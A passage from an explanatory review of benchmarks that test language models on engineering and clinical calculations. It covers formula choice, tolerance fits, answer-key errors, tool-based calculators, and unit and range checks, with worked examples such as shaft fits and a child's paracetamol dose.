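Answers in the third band are the hardest to catch in practice. They have the right order of magnitude, so an engineer who makes a rough mental estimate may see nothing wrong.

The credits are a poor guide to safety in this band. Suppose the true heating rate is 100 watts per square centimetre. Answers of 60 and 140 both score 0.3, although the first could lead to a shield that burns through and the second to one that is heavier than necessary. A model that declines to answer scores zero, so it would score higher by guessing 60. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that a plausible but unjustified number is more dangerous than a refusal.

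The researchers also had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, grade the working on eight criteria, including the choice of formula. One problem asks for a proof that certain pressure and force coefficients stop depending on speed when it is very high. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 both reached the right conclusion, but GPT-5.2 used a theory that holds only at moderate supersonic speeds and scored 20 out of 100, while GLM-5 used the appropriate theory and scored 100.

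GPT-5.2 averaged 87.9 for its working, but its scores differed greatly between topics. It averaged 93.1 on Newtonian theory, a standard way to estimate pressure on a surface, and 12.0 on viscous interaction, which concerns how the slow layer of air next to the surface affects the pressure. The overall average is therefore a poor guide for engineers who work on viscous interaction. The researchers suggest that models see less training text about specialist topics, which seems likely, although they didn't test it.

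Every model for which the paper lists separate marks scored lowest on stating and justifying its assumptions. Of the faults the grader labelled, about 18% were wrong choices of formula, the most common kind, and about 14% were invented formulas, constants or laws. These shares are rough because the grader often ran out of space before listing the faults. The paper's model counts are also inconsistent, since it reports testing 13 models but ranks 12 and excludes six.

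Wrong formulas were the most common error on the heat-shield questions, while calculation slips were the most common on the exam problems. Differences between the questions probably explain much of this, since a model can't choose the wrong formula if the question supplies the right one. But the two tests also used different models and different error labels, and the heat-shield results come from older models. A direct comparison would need the same models to answer both sets of questions.

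### From textbook problems to open ones

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, tested 16 models on problems at three levels of difficulty. They illustrate the levels with a delivery drone:

- At Level 1, the drone uses 200 watts for 30 minutes, and the model has to calculate the energy in joules.
- At Level 2, the drone flies 6 km at 30 km/h. It needs 180 watts on the flat half of the route and 20% more on the uphill half. The model has to decide whether a given battery is big enough.
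- At Level 3, the model has to design a drone delivery system for a city that balances range, payload and cost.

The Level 2 problem takes several steps but has a definite answer. Each half of the route takes six minutes, so the drone uses 21.6 watt-hours uphill and 18 on the flat, or 39.6 in total. The battery holds 88.8 watt-hours, which is more than enough. The Level 3 problem has no definite answer, and a good response would consider things the question doesn't mention, such as wind or an ageing battery.

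Most models got between 70% and 90% of the Level 1 problems right. At Level 2, the best models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed above 80%, while several small ones fell below 40%. For Level 3, Zhou and colleagues used 43 problems from modelling competitions and marked the responses against the organisers' criteria. The best models scored close to 7.0 and small ones under 4.0, while solutions by competition winners and top students averaged 8.58. The gap between the models and an ordinary working engineer may therefore be smaller. The models are also well over a year old.

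The researchers then changed the details and numbers in each problem without changing its structure. At Level 2 this lowered accuracy by 9.3% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only about 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhou and colleagues take the larger drops as a sign that some models rely on patterns from problems they have already seen. Some of the new numbers may also have been harder to work with.

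Most models did best on another version, which left only the mathematics. Much of the difficulty, especially for small models, was therefore in turning a description into equations. A user who tests a model on ready-made equations will learn little about how it handles a description of a real machine.

### Running the design in simulation

In *EngiBench*, people had to judge the open-ended answers. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a test that marks designs automatically, with 101 tasks from nine areas of engineering. The model proposes a design, and a program runs it in a simulator or checks it with a purpose-written script. In one task, the model designs a controller to regulate the temperature of a stirred tank. Infinitely many controllers would work, so the program measures how the simulated tank behaves and passes any design that meets all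 the requirements, rather than comparing it with a reference.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.4% of the time. No model passed any of the five tasks on analogue circuits. The best pass rate was 50.0% for structures and 28.6% for mechanical systems, which had only seven tasks. Even the most consistent model, o1, passed all three attempts on only 62% of the tasks it passed at least once.

Guo and colleagues then gave four models the simulation results and let them revise their designs. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of the 71 tasks in this part of the study. Engineers need a simulator to use a model this way. Without one, they have only the model's first answer, which for o3 was wrong about two times in three.

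The researchers also labelled the faults in failed designs from three models. For o4-mini, 33.3% of the labels were for missing engineering knowledge, 25.2% for breaking a limit stated in the task and 9.0% for miscalculation. The other two models had a similar pattern. Breaking a stated limit is particularly awkward for users because the design can be sound engineering for different requirements.

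These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better, so the pass rates don't show how well a model released in late 2026 would perform. Marking by simulation will stay useful for longer, but a simulation tests only the requirements programmed into it, so a bracket that is strong enough in simulation may still be impossible to machine.

*StructureClaw* (2026) tests AI agents that carry out structural analysis. It logs what the agent does at each stage, so a tester can see whether the agent really built a model of the structure and ran the analysis. But the researchers warn that the log doesn't prove that the engineering is correct. They also compare the agent's structural model strictly with a reference that may not cover every equivalent solution. They don't measure full compliance with building codes, so a good score would not show that a design is legal to build.

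### Reading drawings

Most of the problems so far are in text, but engineers often record dimensions and tolerances on drawings. A model reading numbers from a drawing can make the same kind of extraction error as one that reads the wrong column of a company's accounts.

*Enginuity* (2026) tested leading models on diagrams from US military service manuals. The models located 61% to 87% of the components but averaged only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 on questions that required reasoning about a diagram. There were just 60 of these questions, and a language model marked the answers. The models' descriptions of components also scored very low, but much of that was due to the scoring method, which counted words shared with a reference description. A method that compared meanings gave scores two to six times as high.

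Mechanical drawings carry more exact information. *MechVQA* (2026) has about 21,000 questions on 3,300 such drawings. To answer, a model may have to read a symbol, match a feature across two views or apply a drafting standard. The paper calls general-purpose models brittle on these drawings and says that misread characters are not the only cause of their failures, but the studies it cites as evidence were published between 2022 and 2025. *LED-BENCH* (2026) uses very large drawings, where the model has to connect a small label to the right object and combine details from distant parts of the sheet.

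A test that uses engineering drawings may not test whether a model can read the numbers on them. In one task in *Blueprint2CAD* (2026), a model sees a drawing and has to pick the matching part from four images. The three wrong parts are chosen at random, so they will often have an obviously different shape. A model could do well without reading any dimensions, so a good score is weak evidence that it can read a tolerance.

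### A shaft that has to slide

No workshop can make a shaft exactly 25 mm across, so the drawing gives a smallest and a largest permitted diameter. Engineers usually specify these limits with a short code from ISO 286, an international standard, made up of a letter and a number. The letter sets where the permitted range lies relative to the nominal size, and the number sets how wide the range is, as a worked example from RoyMech, an online engineering reference, illustrates. Capital letters are for holes and small letters for shafts. ISO publishes tables of the resulting limits.

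For a nominal size of 25 mm, an H7 hole may measure from 25.000 to 25.021 mm. The table gives three shafts an engineer might pair with it, with all dimensions in millimetres.

| Shaft | Deviation from 25 mm | Permitted diameter | Fit in an H7 hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| g6 | −0.020 to −0.007 | 24.980 to 24.993 | always loose, by 0.007 to 0.041 |
| k6 | +0.002 to +0.015 | 25.002 to 25.015 | from 0.019 loose to 0.015 tight |
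| p6 | +0.022 to +0.035 | 25.022 to 25.035 | always tight, by 0.001 to 0.035 |

The g6 shaft has the most clearance, 0.041 mm, when the hole is largest and the shaft is smallest (25.021 − 24.980). It has the least, 0.007 mm, when the hole is smallest and the shaft is largest (25.000 − 24.993), so any g6 shaft will slide in any H7 hole. Even the smallest p6 shaft is 0.001 mm larger than the largest hole. Simply Bearings' *ISO 286 Limits and Fits reference* lists H7/p6 as a press fit that needs force to assemble.

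Suppose an engineer asks for a shaft that slides in the hole, and a model answers "25 p6, +0.022 to +0.035 mm". The answer looks professional, with the right units and the correct limits for p6, but the letter "p" is wrong, and a workshop that followed it would make a shaft that doesn't slide.

A different mistake could do much less harm. If the model chose g6 correctly but read the limits for a 40 mm shaft, it would give −0.025 to −0.009 mm. These limits are also wrong, but the shaft would still slide, with a clearance of 0.009 to 0.046 mm. A score that marked both answers only as wrong would not show this difference.

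An acceptance band based on the diameter would be worse, because it could pass the press fit. The middles of the g6 and p6 ranges, 24.9865 mm and 25.0285 mm, differ by 0.042 mm, and the 0.2% band that Gull and colleagues use allows 0.05 mm on a 25 mm shaft. Marking the deviations instead would not be enough, because their rule also ignores plus and minus signs. It would accept +0.007 to +0.020 mm in place of −0.020 to −0.007 mm, and a shaft made to those limits could be 0.020 mm larger than the hole. Both rules are reasonable for exam problems, where sign conventions and rounding vary, but for a fit the tester has to require the exact limits and signs.

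There is little evidence on how often models choose the wrong fit. The tests using exam problems, heat shields and simulated designs don't isolate this mistake, and reading a tolerance already on a drawing is a different task from choosing one. A high score on any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will specify a shaft correctly. There is also little evidence on how often models apply a design code clause from an old edition or from another country's rules.

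A workshop can test this with its own past drawings. The tester describes what each joint has to do, leaves out the fit code, and asks the model for both the code and the limits. The questions should cover several sizes and include joints that slide, joints that need a press and joints where either could happen. For each answer, the tester records whether the parts would fit together as intended and whether the limits match the published table for the code the model chose. In the p6 answer, the limits match the table but the parts would not fit as intended.

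## Supplying the formula and running the arithmetic in code

An engineer looks up the limits for a g6 shaft in a table, and a doctor types a patient's results into a calculator. Neither has to remember the rule or do the sums by hand, and a model doesn't have to either. Open-book prompting gives it the rule. In tool-based calculation, program code or a calculator does the arithmetic, and the model supplies only the inputs. Together they make a procedure with five steps:

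1. Choose the rule that fits the question.
2. Put that rule in the prompt, with its version, its constants and the unit of each input.
3. Have the model extract the inputs from the document, each with its unit and the place it came from.
4. Run code that someone has already tested on questions with known answers.
5. Return the result with a trace, which is a record of the rule, the inputs and the calculation.

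Most of the evidence on this procedure comes from MedCalc-Bench. Each of its questions contains a patient note and asks for the result of one of 55 clinical calculators. One note describes a 51-year-old man who weighed 49 kg. His creatinine was 1.0 at a heart clinic on 28 July 2016 and 2.0 in an emergency department six days later. The question asks for his Cockcroft-Gault clearance. The inputs should come from the first emergency visit or hospital admission, so the answer is

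(140 − 51) × 49 / (72 × 2.0) = 30.3

Every step can go wrong, even in a calculation this short. The rule in the prompt has to say which weight to use. GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, extracted the wrong creatinine value when Krohn-Grimberghe gave it the note. It took the value from the clinic visit, which doubles the answer to 60.6. When asked for the date the man was first admitted, it gave the date of the clinic visit.

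A program would have turned the same wrong input into the same 60.6. Programs also have faults, which a single test may not reveal. A program that left out the 0.85 multiplier for women would still give this man the right answer. The trace matters because few readers would question an ordinary value like 60.6, but a doctor who sees "creatinine 1.0, heart clinic, 28 July" can tell which visit the creatinine value came from.

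### What supplying the formula changes

*MedCalc-Bench* introduced the test in 2024 and found none of the models it covered reliable enough for clinical use. Models without tools still do poorly on average. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models in 71 configurations without a calculator, and the mean score was 43.9%, though some of the models were very small.

Krohn-Grimberghe added each calculator's specification to the prompt to test how much of the difficulty comes from remembering formulas. A specification gives the formula or scoring table and defines each input and its unit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

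| Prompt | GLM-4.6V, 1,100 questions | GLM-4.7, 275 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Note and question only | 51.9 | 36.0 |
| With the specification | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| With the specification and extra guidance | 82.0 | 84.0 |

Both models improved substantially, but GLM-4.6V may have used tools to reach its initial 51.9%. Both models could run Python, although the prompt didn't tell them to. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V did so on some questions, which would explain why it beat its successor by 16 points before either had the formula. Its gain of 29.6 points is therefore not a clean measure of the formula's effect. GLM-4.7 gained 49.5 points, though on a quarter as many questions.

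Some of the gain may come from changes other than removing the model's reliance on memory. The specification came from the benchmark's own programs, so it gave the model the version of the formula used in marking. The new prompt also asked for every input with its unit, which the original prompt did not.

With the extra guidance, the models had to list the patient's visits in order and take the inputs from the first emergency visit or admission. This fixed the error in the kidney example, but over the whole test GLM-4.6V got only six more questions right and GLM-4.7 got four fewer.

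With the formula in the prompt, the remaining errors came mostly from extraction and arithmetic. In one calculation, GLM-4.7 had to raise 0.9938 to the power of 53, which is the age term in the 2021 kidney filtration equation for a 53-year-old. It wrote 0.7246 instead of 0.7192, an error a calculator would not make. An error of 0.7% is well within a 5% acceptance band, but it can push an answer outside the band when combined with other errors.

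Krohn-Grimberghe then gave the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong to a stronger model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search and tools. It solved 140 of them, bringing the two models' combined total to 1,042 out of 1,100, or 94.7%. Of the remaining 58, Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 to faults in the benchmark or its marking and judged 10 ambiguous. Counting those 29 as correct raises the estimated ceiling to 97.4%.

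Both estimates are generous because they assume that the stronger model would also have solved the 902 questions it was not given, and because retrying only the failed questions can raise the total but never lower it.

From these results, Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to extraction. The 30-point figure depends on the doubtful baseline. The arithmetic figure is the gap between the mid-range models and GPT-5.2 Thinking when both have the formula. A stronger model probably also reads patient notes better, so part of that gap comes from extraction.

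Supplying the rule helps most when a question turns on a formula. The sheet of dosing limits in DoseBench helped much less.

### Mistakes in the answer key

A test of medical calculation needs correct calculators of its own. Krohn-Grimberghe compared all 55 of MedCalc-Bench's programs with published sources and reports more than 20 errors. In an index of chronic illness, a misspelled label ("liver_diease") gave patients with liver disease no points for it. Another program, which converts opioid doses to equivalent morphine doses, used a factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches. The current US guideline has 2.4, so the result was about 18 times too low. A third program multiplied where it should have divided, and all three would run without an error message.

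The inputs behind the reference answers had errors too. The benchmark's creators had GPT-4 extract the inputs from the notes, then used scripts to calculate the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate all 1,047 answers in the original test set without seeing the old ones. They usually required four of the five to agree, and obtained a new answer for 887 questions.

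For 220 of those questions, the new answer differed from the old one by more than 5%. For another 66, the copies agreed that the question had no valid answer. These 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. Another question asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions without seeing either version. The new answers matched the physicians' on 37 questions, and the original answers matched on 10. Because Ye and colleagues chose questions with large disagreements, the original answers are correct much more often overall than 10 times in 50. The new answers could also be wrong, since only one physician reviewed each question and five copies of the same model can share a mistake.

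The errors in the original answers made models look less accurate than they were. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. The errors also made training less effective. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on each set of answers, and the copy trained on the new answers scored 13.5 points higher on the physicians' questions.

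The benchmark's creators have since released MedCalc-Bench Verified, which has 1,100 questions and revised answers. Krohn-Grimberghe used this version, so his scores are not comparable with scores on the original. An organisation that tests a model against its own past calculations should expect similar problems. Wherever the model disagrees with the records, someone should redo the calculation before counting the model's answer as wrong.

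### A calculator that a model writes and tests

An October 2026 system automates the whole procedure. As *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* describes, it prepares each of the 55 calculators once:

- It searches reference sites such as MDCalc, a popular collection of medical calculators, and a model turns the results into a specification with the inputs, formula, conditions and form of the answer.
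- GPT-5.5 writes a Python program from the specification.
- The system runs the program on eight past questions, using inputs already known to be correct. If any answer is wrong, GPT-5.5 sees the expected and actual results and tries to repair the program, for up to four rounds.
- The system stores the finished program and uses it for every later patient.

The researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to read the patient notes and put the inputs into fixed fields. For example, a weight field takes a number and a permitted unit, while a diabetes field takes only true or false. The stored program then calculates the answer, so neither model does arithmetic on the patient's numbers.

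On the 1,100 questions in MedCalc-Bench Verified, 97.47% of the inputs and 86.73% of the final answers were correct. When the researchers trained the same small model to write the answer directly, it got 69.46% right. When they kept the programs but removed the field definitions and worked examples from the extraction prompt, 79.18% of the answers were correct.

The researchers also compared different sets of programs, running each set first with the correct inputs and then with the inputs Qwen3-8B had extracted. The accuracy figures are percentages.

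| Who wrote the programs, and how | Crashes | Accuracy with correct inputs | Accuracy from patient notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, without looking up rules or making repairs | 0 | 74.45 | 73.27 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, with both | 21 | 84.45 | 76.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, with both | 4 | 89.00 | 82.82 |
| GPT-5.5, with both | 0 | 94.91 | 86.73 |

When GPT-5.5 worked without looking up the rules, its programs never crashed, but they got about a quarter of the answers wrong even with the correct inputs. A program can therefore run without errors and still use the wrong formula. Looking up the rules and repairing the programs raised their accuracy by 20 points, though the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

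Eight random examples are also too few to test a program with many branches. If a rule has a special case that applies to one patient in 20, the chance that all eight examples miss it is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Testing each steroid once would have exposed a fault in GPT-5.5's steroid converter. The program checked the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", which contains the shorter name. It therefore treated 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone as cortisone and gave an equivalent of 4.89 mg of dexamethasone, while the benchmark's answer is 6.03 mg.

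The 66 errors that the researchers attribute to the programs may include some from the handover between the two stages. With the correct inputs, the same programs got only 56 questions wrong. So in at least ten cases, an input that counted as correct seems to have led to a different answer, perhaps because the program misread its format.

### Why 97% of the inputs is not enough

The 55 calculators have 328 input fields between them, or about six each. Suppose a model gets each input right 97.47% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all six right is

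0.9747⁶ ≈ 0.86

so about one patient in seven would have at least one wrong input. With 12 inputs the chance falls to about 0.74. To get all six inputs right for 99 patients in 100, the model would need to be right 99.8% of the time on each one.

This is only an illustration, and it is close to the system's actual accuracy of 86.73% by coincidence. One patient in seven would be about 157 of the 1,100, but only 80 of the wrong answers involved an extraction error. The errors may cluster in the same difficult notes, so that fewer patients are affected.

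Some wrong inputs also leave the answer unchanged. The HEART score gives 2 points for three or more risk factors, so missing one of five doesn't change the score. The patient whose high cholesterol the model missed had exactly three, so his score fell from 5 to 4. The benchmark counts that as wrong, although both scores mean moderate risk.

Those 80 extraction errors amount to 7.3% of the questions, more than the 3 to 5 points in Krohn-Grimberghe's split. The extraction error rate depends on the model that reads the notes, so users need to measure it for their own model and documents. They should count the documents in which every input is correct, because scoring inputs individually overstates accuracy.

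### Stored calculators and new code

The October system writes each program once and reuses it. A model can also write new code for every question, which needs no preparation.

In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) compared small models trained to write a short script for each patient with the same models trained to write the answer directly. Average accuracy on MedCalc-Bench was 54.4% with scripts and 33.4% with direct answers for LLaMA3-8B, and 57.9% and 37.3% for Mistral-7B. The scripts still contained wrong coefficients, inputs and unit conversions. Further training on pairs of correct and faulty scripts added less than two percentage points to either model's accuracy.

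Ming and colleagues also tested the models on synthetic intensive-care records, asking them to count the readings that met a criterion, such as a value above a threshold. LLaMA3-8B's scripts gave the right count 97.6% of the time, but the model correctly extracted only 82.1% of the relevant readings. Some of the correct counts therefore seem to have come from the wrong readings. A reader would need a trace that lists the readings to discover this.

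A stronger model does much better with new code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports 86.24% on MedCalc-Bench Verified, averaged over five runs in which the model wrote and ran Python for each question. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.24%. The October system scored about the same, 86.73%, with an extraction model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. It takes an average of 2.6 seconds per patient, but works only for the 55 calculators it has prepared.

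An older experiment compared the two approaches more directly, and stored calculators did better. According to *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a 2026 review, Goodell and colleagues found that purpose-built calculators cut the share of wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based ones. Agents that could only look up rules or write their own code did worse. Current models write better code, so the gap may now be smaller.

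People can test a stored calculator before anyone relies on it, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Because everyone uses the same code, a correction reaches every user, but so does a bug, as happened with the misspelled liver disease label.

A large library is hard to test thoroughly. *AgentMD* describes a system that wrote more than 2,000 risk calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. In a sample of 100, the calculators passed 91.6% of their tests, so about one test in 12 failed. A faulty calculator stored in the library will repeat the same error until someone fixes it.

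*LabFactory* (2026) describes a more careful way to test a catalogue of 55 clinical calculators. One set of checks gives each calculator the correct inputs, so any wrong answer must come from the calculator. Another set tests the whole system by varying the wording, field order and unit spelling. The system returns each answer with the inputs it used and the derivation.

A stored calculator is better for a calculation that people will repeat. Its tests should include at least one case for every branch of the rule, values on both sides of every threshold and every unit it accepts. New code suits a calculation that has no stored calculator. Before using the result, the user should run the code on a similar question with a known answer. Checking one script gives little assurance about the next, because the model may write it differently.

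### When the question does not name the rule

Most of these tests name the calculator the model should use. In practice, a doctor may ask about a patient's risk of stroke and bleeding before prescribing a blood thinner, without naming the two scores that estimate those risks. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested questions like this.

Their system searches a library of 77 calculators, picks the ones it needs, extracts the inputs and runs the calculators. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, it got 80.2% of the scores right when the question named a single calculator and 59.5% when the question described a goal that required several. With the same model, the system from *From Scores to Steps*, which looks up a formula and then writes code, got 75.4% on the first kind of question and 13.7% on the second.

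Zhao and colleagues list 1,120 errors for questions that need several calculators, and 883 of them were failures to find or choose the right calculators. This seems to conflict with their conclusion that extraction becomes the main difficulty in such questions. When the question named one calculator, 929 of 936 errors were wrong values, units or categories. These counts are rough, because the paper describes a manual review of only 50 cases.

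The answer key probably makes choosing a rule look like a bigger problem than it is. For most of these questions, Zhao and colleagues took the calculators that MedCalc-Bench happened to use for the same patient and treated them as the complete correct set. They then had GPT-5.1 write a question to fit them. A system that chose another reasonable calculator would lose marks.

Some calculators also need the result of another calculator as an input. For 62 patients scored with these calculators, the system got 75.8% of the final scores right. Without its checks on the extracted inputs, it got 64.5% right, a difference of seven patients.

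A user can avoid much of this difficulty by naming the rule. If the user doesn't know which rule applies, the system can propose one and wait for someone to confirm it before calculating, because a wrong rule is easier to notice then than from the result.

### Financial and engineering calculations

There is less evidence of this kind outside medicine. In 2025, a company that runs online calculators gave five leading chatbots 500 everyday problems in subjects including finance, physics and health. Each chatbot got between 45% and 63% right. About 35% of the errors were in rounding, which the company marked strictly, and another 33% were calculation mistakes, most of which code would prevent. The company has an interest in showing that people still need calculators, and all five models are now more than a year old.

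The five steps are the same for a financial or engineering figure, and the stored calculator can be a spreadsheet with locked formulas. The model fills in the input cells, with a page reference beside each one, and the spreadsheet calculates the figure.

In finance, choosing the rule often means choosing a definition. Suppose an analyst wants a company's average annual growth from 2021 to 2026, when its revenue rose from $100 million to $161 million. The formula is

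growth = (final revenue / initial revenue)^(1/n) − 1

where n is the number of years between the two figures. From 2021 to 2026 is five years, so growth was 10.0% a year. A model that counts the calendar years from 2021 to 2026 will enter 6, and the spreadsheet will return 8.3%. The prompt should therefore define n as well as give the formula.

Code removes the arithmetic errors, but the result will still be wrong if the input or formula is wrong. Suppose a steel beam has a span of 5 metres, a uniform load of 6 kilonewtons per metre, a stiffness E of 200 gigapascals and a second moment of area I of 8,000 cm⁴. It sags 3.05 mm in the middle if its ends can rotate freely, but only 0.61 mm if both ends are clamped. An engineering library would have a tested program for each case. If the model calls the clamped version for a beam that simply rests on its supports, the program will return 0.61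 mm, even though the inputs and arithmetic in the trace are correct. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the name of the program with the way the beam is actually supported.

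## Checking units, ranges and totals

After code produces a number, more code can test it before anyone uses it. A dimensional check tests whether the units in the calculation combine to give the unit the answer should have. A range check tests whether the answer lies between preset limits, and a reconciliation check tests whether related figures agree as they must, such as a total and its parts. These checks take little computation and give the same result every time, but each detects only certain errors. The 0.61 mm result for the beam that the model wrongly treated as clamped would pass all three, because it is a length, is small enough for a floor and follows exactly from the inputs.

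A child's dose makes a convenient test case. The numbers are an exercise in arithmetic, not medical advice. The child weighs 12 kg, the rule is 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, and the liquid contains 160 mg in every 5 mL, which is 32 mg per mL. The dose is

12 kg × 15 mg/kg = 180 mg

and the volume is

180 mg / (32 mg/mL) = 5.6 mL

### Units

In a dimensional check, the program keeps each value's unit and multiplies and divides the units along with the numbers. In the first line above, kilograms cancel and leave milligrams. In the second, milligrams cancel and leave millilitres, a correct unit for volume.

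Suppose the model skips the second line and gives 180 as the volume. The units come to milligrams, which no program can convert to millilitres without a concentration, so the check rejects the answer. 180 mL of this liquid contains 5,760 mg, 32 times the intended dose. People also confuse the two units. In a survey of Swiss doctors, *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, one respondent described a mix-up of milligrams and millilitres with Oxynorm, a brand of the opioid oxycodone.

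The program has to work out the unit from the inputs. If it only checks the unit at the end of the model's reply, "180 mL" will pass, because the question asked for a volume.

Programmers can use a unit library such as Pint for Python, which converts 0.18 g to 180 mg and gives an error when a program tries to add milligrams to millilitres. Much hospital software uses the Unified Code for Units of Measure, a standard that gives each unit one spelling. It is case-sensitive, so "mg" means a milligram and "Mg" means a megagram, or tonne.

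Some correct formulas fail a dimensional check. Cockcroft-Gault multiplies years by kilograms and divides by milligrams per decilitre, yet the answer is in millilitres per minute. Its constants come from patient data and have units that the formula doesn't state. For such formulas, the program should check the unit of each input instead, accepting a weight only in kilograms or a unit it can convert to kilograms. The October 2026 system in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* checks inputs this way.

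A dimensional check misses any error that leaves the units unchanged. If a model calculates a beam's deflection with the clamped-beam constant, 1/384, instead of the correct 5/384, the units still work but the answer is one-fifth of what it should be. The check would catch L³ written in place of L⁴, because the result would be a pure number instead of a length.

Missing factors are a common example. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tests models on medical physics, including radiotherapy and radiation shielding, and part of it asks them to find planted errors. Of 150 such errors, 58 are wrong formulas or quantities, 44 are omitted factors, 34 are arithmetic slips and only 14 are unit slips. Many of the omitted factors have no unit, such as the share of time someone spends in a room next to the radiation source. A language model asked to look for omitted factors may still miss some, as GPT-6 Luna did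 with 11 of the 44.

The benchmark's designers chose that mix, so the mix doesn't show how often models make each kind of error. Gull and colleagues examined models' own wrong answers to exam-style engineering problems and found almost no unit or dimension errors. Scale errors are common in company accounts, but a dimensional check won't find those either, because thousands of dollars and millions of dollars are both amounts of money.

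The check also relies on the unit label being correct. It would miss the creatinine error described earlier, in which 134 micromoles per litre became 134 milligrams per decilitre, because both are normal units for creatinine. A range check would find the error, because no patient has a creatinine level anywhere near 134 milligrams per decilitre.

### Finding units in ordinary prose

These checks are harder when the quantities are in sentences. In *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, Zhang (2026) built a program that compares a sentence from a scientific paper with a summary of it. One component finds the quantities in both and uses Pint to compare their dimensions. If the paper gives 12 nanomoles per litre and the summary gives 12 milligrams per millilitre, the program reports a unit error. If the dimensions match but the values differ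 by a factor of ten or more, it reports a scale error.

Zhang tested this program and several alternatives on 1,500 pairs of sentences. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the two kinds of error.

| System | Unit errors | Scale errors |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity finder and Pint only | 0.548 | 0.708 |
| Zhang's full program | 0.620 | 0.612 |
| Small language model trained for the task | 0.923 | 0.896 |
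| GPT-5.5 | 0.975 | 0.958 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.000 | 0.967 |

The fixed rules did much worse than the large models. The conversions are exact, so the errors probably come from finding the quantities and working out which ones to compare. The test may also favour language models, because language models wrote and labelled the sentences, although a human check of 50 pairs confirmed 94% of their labels.

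The small trained model recognised 96.7% of correct summaries, but only 36.5% when Zhang rewrote their quantities in equivalent units, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C. Training on rewritten examples raised the second figure to 98.2%. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that models comparing quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m were less accurate when the two were nearly equal. The models seemed to rely on the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units rather than on an exact conversion. Those tests covered short answers without written reasoning. Together, the two studies suggest using a model to find the quantities and a unit library to convert them.

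A test for tenfold differences also misses smaller errors. If a reaction time is 24 hours in a paper and 48 hours in the summary, the error passes because the units match and the difference is only twofold.

### Limits

Suppose the model misplaces the decimal point and calculates the child's dose as 56 mL. That is a volume, so it passes the dimensional check. But 56 mL contains 1,792 mg, or 149 mg per kilogram, so a range check with a maximum of 15 mg per kilogram will reject it.

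The limits have to fit the patient. An adult's single-dose limit of 1,000 mg would also stop 56 mL, but it would allow 11.2 mL, which is twice this child's correct dose. The check also needs a minimum, because a slip in the other direction gives 0.56 mL, which a maximum alone would not catch.

A wrong strength is harder to find. Manufacturers sell children's paracetamol at 120 mg per 5 mL as well as 160 mg per 5 mL. If the model uses the weaker strength, it divides 180 mg by 24 mg/mL and gets 7.5 mL. But the bottle contains the stronger liquid, so 7.5 mL delivers 240 mg, or 20 mg per kilogram. A range check that uses the model's figure for the strength will calculate 180 mg and pass the dose. The check will also miss a weight of 26 pounds recorded as 26 kg, because it divides the larger dose by the larger weight.

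The table shows what the two checks would do with the model's own inputs and an allowed range of 10 to 15 mg per kilogram. The model rounds down to the nearest 0.1 mL, except in the 0.56 mL slip.

| Error | Model's answer | Drug actually delivered | Dimensional check | Range check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 mL | 179 mg | passes | passes |
| Milligrams taken as millilitres | 180 mL | 5,760 mg | fails | fails |
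| Decimal point too far right | 56 mL | 1,792 mg | passes | fails |
| Decimal point too far left | 0.56 mL | 18 mg | passes | fails |
| Wrong strength | 7.5 mL | 240 mg | passes | passes |
| Pounds recorded as kilograms | 12.1 mL | 387 mg | passes | passes |

The check needs information from another source to find the last two errors. A barcode scan of the bottle would supply the real strength, and 7.5 mL would then fail because it gives 20 mg per kilogram. A range check on the inputs would help catch the weight error, since 26 kg is far too heavy for a typical two-year-old. Hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, have the same weakness. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* notes that they depend on staff entering the right information and that programming errors still occur when the pumps' limits are switched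 on.

Design codes set limits for judging whether a design is acceptable, assuming its numbers are right. US building rules generally limit a floor beam's deflection under people and furniture to 1/360 of its span, which is 13.9 mm for a 5-metre beam. The correct deflection of 3.05 mm and the wrong one of 0.61 mm are both well below this limit. A check for wrong numbers needs a narrower range, such as the range of deflections for similar beams in past projects.

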